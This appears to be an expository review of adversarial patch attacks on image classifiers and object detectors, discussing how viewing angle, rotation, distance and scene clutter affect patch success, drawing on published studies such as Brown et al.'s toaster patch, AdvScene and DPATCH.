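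### Turning the patch

Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, measured how camera distance and angle affect universal patches. With full access to ResNet-50, they trained patches for 15 target labels, five each from easy, middle and hard groups. For each angle or distance, they digitally warped the patch to look as it would through a camera with a 60-degree field of view, then pasted it at random positions into 320 ImageNet photographs.

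Their measure averages targeted success over the whole range of conditions tested:

mAST = (1/|C|) × Σ_c [ 1/(β − α) × ∫ S_c(φ) dφ ]

Here S_c(φ) is the success rate of the patch for label c at angle or distance φ, the integral runs from α to β, and C is the set of target labels. The table gives this average for patches trained over increasingly wide ranges. The distance units are arbitrary.

| What varied | Range in training | Easy labels | Middle labels | Hard labels |
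|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning away from the camera | none | 34% | 26% | 6% |
| | up to 20° either way | 43% | 34% | 9% |
| | up to 40° | 48% | 45% | 9% |
| | up to 60° | 52% | 47% | 7% |
| Rotation within the image | none | 8% | 6% | 1% |
| | up to 45° either way | 49% | 35% | 4% |
| | up to 90° | 65% | 50% | 2% |
| | up to 180° | 81% | 49% | 2% |
| Distance | always 7 | 31% | 22% | 4% |
| | 6 to 8 | 53% | 41% | 13% |
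| | 5 to 9 | 56% | 52% | 14% |
| | 4 to 10 | 67% | 57% | 20% |

Success dropped steeply once the patch had turned about 60 degrees away from the camera and was zero in almost every case by 70 degrees. Training on a wider range of angles let patches work at more angles but did not move this limit. The tests ran from 90 degrees on one side to 90 on the other, so a patch that always worked up to 60 degrees and never beyond would average 67% success, compared with the 52% reached by the easy labels.

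Lennon and colleagues attribute the limit to foreshortening, which squeezes the pattern in one direction. Turning the patch also makes it cover less of the image, which must contribute too. A patch 7 units away and turned by 60 degrees covers as much of the image as one facing the camera from 9.9 units, so comparing the two would show how much of the loss comes from the squeezing itself.

Coverage isn't the whole explanation, because rotating a patch changes its success rate but not its area. For the easy and middle labels, patches trained only upright had success rates near 100% when upright, but the rates fell as soon as the patch was rotated. Training with rotation prevented much of this drop but lowered the peak success rate. In the caption to their printable sticker, Brown and colleagues advise keeping it within 20 degrees of upright, close to the 22.5-degree limit in their training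 code.

A closer patch looks larger, so it shows more detail and is more likely to hide the object. Coverage falls by a factor of 6.25 as the distance grows from 4 to 10 units, and the patches worked better when they looked larger, even within the range they were trained for. The paper doesn't give the patch's size, so the distances can't be converted into coverage.

When Lennon and colleagues combined turning and rotation on a 21×21 grid of angles, each affected the attack's success much as it had alone. All these figures are for digital patches under ideal conditions, with no changes in lighting.

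### Printed patches in real scenes

*AdvScene* adds a physical test, with a printed patch attached to each of seven objects (three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder) and about 305 photographs of each object from different viewpoints. The experimenters computed the patches with full access to the classifier, a vision transformer. The table gives the share of photographs that received the attacker's label.

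| Distance | Less than 15° from head-on | 15° to 45° | More than 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | – |

Close to the object, the attack succeeded on most photographs taken nearly head-on and almost none taken at steep angles. In nearly head-on photographs, the success rate hardly changed with distance up to 3 metres, but beyond that it fell by more than half. The 66.9% success rate at steep angles from 1 to 3 metres is an exception. A few objects with strong patches may account for most of those successes, but the table doesn't give the number of photographs in each cell.

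The same experiment tested the usual shortcut of warping a digital patch to the right angle and pasting it into the image. At close range and a steep angle, the shortcut predicted 59.9% success, but the printed patch succeeded only 0.2% of the time. Lennon and colleagues used a similar kind of warping, so a printed patch might fail at smaller angles than their simulated patch did. Head-on and beyond 3 metres, the shortcut underestimated the attack, predicting 13.9% success when the printed patch achieved 24.7%.

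In a larger test, *AdvScene* moved a virtual camera through computer reconstructions of 59 real scenes, each centred on one object. Targeted attacks succeeded most often near the viewpoint for which the patch was made, and less often as the camera moved away. Larger patches generally did better, but patches of every size failed when the camera was too far away or at too steep an angle. Patches trained on only one view almost never succeeded from other views. Adding geometric changes during training helped far more than adding blur or noise.

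### Why objects compete for the label

A cluttered scene can have several objects, a textured background, or a main object that fills little of the frame, and each of these could affect a patch differently.

ImageNet photographs often contain more than one object, but each has only one official label. The contest built on the collection allowed five guesses per image because labelling every object would have cost too much, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues had people examine 10,000 of the validation photographs and found objects from two or more ImageNet classes in 2,156 of them. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the validation set and found that 33.3% of its images need several labels.

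A classifier turns its raw scores z into probabilities with the softmax formula:

P(k) = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j)

A classifier's label probabilities add up to 1, so evidence for one label lowers the probability of the others. In an invented example, a large banana alone on a table scores 12 and a patch gives "toaster" a score of 10, so "toaster" gets 12% of the probability and the patch fails. If the scene is cluttered and the banana is smaller, the banana might score 9, a notebook 8 and a mug 7. "Toaster" still scores 10 but now gets 64%, so the patch succeeds. Clutter would help the attacker in this case because the banana's score falls, but it could hurt if one of the added objects had a very high score.

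When a photograph contains several objects, an untargeted attack can count as successful even if the new label is also true of the scene. For example, a patch might make the network switch from "banana" to "notebook" when both are on the table. Tsipras and colleagues found that networks' accuracy was about 10% lower on photographs with several objects, but the gap almost vanished when naming any object in the picture counted as correct. Some of the untargeted success on cluttered photographs may come from such switches.

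### The banana and the toaster

If networks learn to pick the most salient item in the frame, as Brown and colleagues argue, a salient enough patch should determine the label whatever else is in view. In their real-scene example, VGG16 classified a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker of the patch on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

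Placing the sticker beside the banana raised the raw score for "toaster" relative to "banana" by at least 8 points. Before the sticker was added, "toaster" had at most 3% of the probability, so its score was at least ln(97/3), or 3.5 points, below the score for "banana". Afterwards, it was at least ln(99/1), or 4.6 points, above the score for "banana".

The demonstration doesn't show how clutter affects the result, because Brown and colleagues didn't vary the number of objects or report success rates for simple and crowded scenes. The scene also had little clutter, with only two objects on a table, and VGG16 identified one of them with near certainty.

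Their digital test provides some indirect evidence about the effect of other objects, because it used ordinary ImageNet photographs. If a patch succeeds on 90% of randomly chosen photographs, and a third of all the photographs show several labelled objects, it must succeed on at least 70% of that third, even if it never fails on the others. If only a fifth show several objects, the minimum is 50%. The presence of several objects evidently doesn't stop a large patch from working, but it could still raise or lower the success rate considerably.

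It is also only partly true that networks learn to find the most salient item. For 650 of the 2,156 photographs with several objects, most people chose a main object that didn't match the ImageNet label. Networks still predicted the ImageNet label much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. For example, they label some pictures "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, when people consider the military uniform the main object. Volkov and colleagues explain that the label usually comes from the search query that found the photograph. Networks therefore learn something closer to which label a picture would have in ImageNet than to what stands out in it. A patch has to supply strong evidence for a label, whether or not a person would notice it first.

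### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to hold a patch fixed and measure how a classifier's error rate changes with the number of objects, the background or the main object's size. LaVAN found that images with some original labels resisted its attack, which suggests that a photograph's content matters, but most of those labels were probably tested on one or two pictures each.

The closest comparison for clutter is in *AdvScene*. As the view changed, the patch's effect fell off faster in its 28 driving scenes than in its object-centred scenes. The driving scenes had more complex backgrounds, but they also had smaller targets and more oblique views, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of clutter. The test also used only object detectors, not classifiers.

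Moving the camera back from a table changes more than the patch's coverage, because the banana also shrinks and more of the room comes into view. In the usual digital test, the patch shrinks while the object stays the same size. The banana therefore probably influences the classifier less in a photograph taken from 2 metres than in a digital close-up, even if the patch covers 0.6% of both images. This makes it risky to estimate a patch's maximum working distance from a digital size curve.

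Much of the data for a first test of whether patches work better or worse in crowded scenes already exists. Volkov and colleagues drew boxes around the immediately visible objects in ImageNet's validation photographs, and PatchMap contains ResNet-50's predictions for patches at thousands of positions on photographs from the same set. Researchers could sort PatchMap's results by the number and size of the boxes.

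### Detectors label each object separately

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels each box separately, so a toaster in one corner need not affect the label of a banana in another. Brown and colleagues expected a detector to label their patch "toaster" without changing its labels for the rest of the image.

In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues pasted the toaster patch into a scene with several objects, and the detector Faster R-CNN still recognized all of them correctly. They explain that Faster R-CNN classifies about 20,000 candidate regions of an image, far more than a patch designed to change one label can affect. Their evidence is a single illustration with no success rate. The detectors in their main experiments can label only 20 kinds of object, not including toasters. If the illustration used one of those detectors, it could not have tested whether the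 patch would be labelled "toaster".

Labeling each object separately gives a detector little protection against a patch trained to attack it. Liu and colleagues trained a 20×20-pixel patch to make Faster R-CNN detect only one object in the image, a television at the patch's location. A patch in the top-left corner reduced the detector's mean average precision, which reflects both how many objects it finds and how often it is right, from 75.1% to 0.98%.

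*Breaking the Illusion* (2024) found that, in an indoor scene, its patch suppressed detections only within a certain radius of the object, although the effect has been described as independent of location. The radius depended on the patch's size, the object and the resolution of the scene. Larger patches suppressed more detections, with a clear difference between patches scaled to 12% and 30% of the image.
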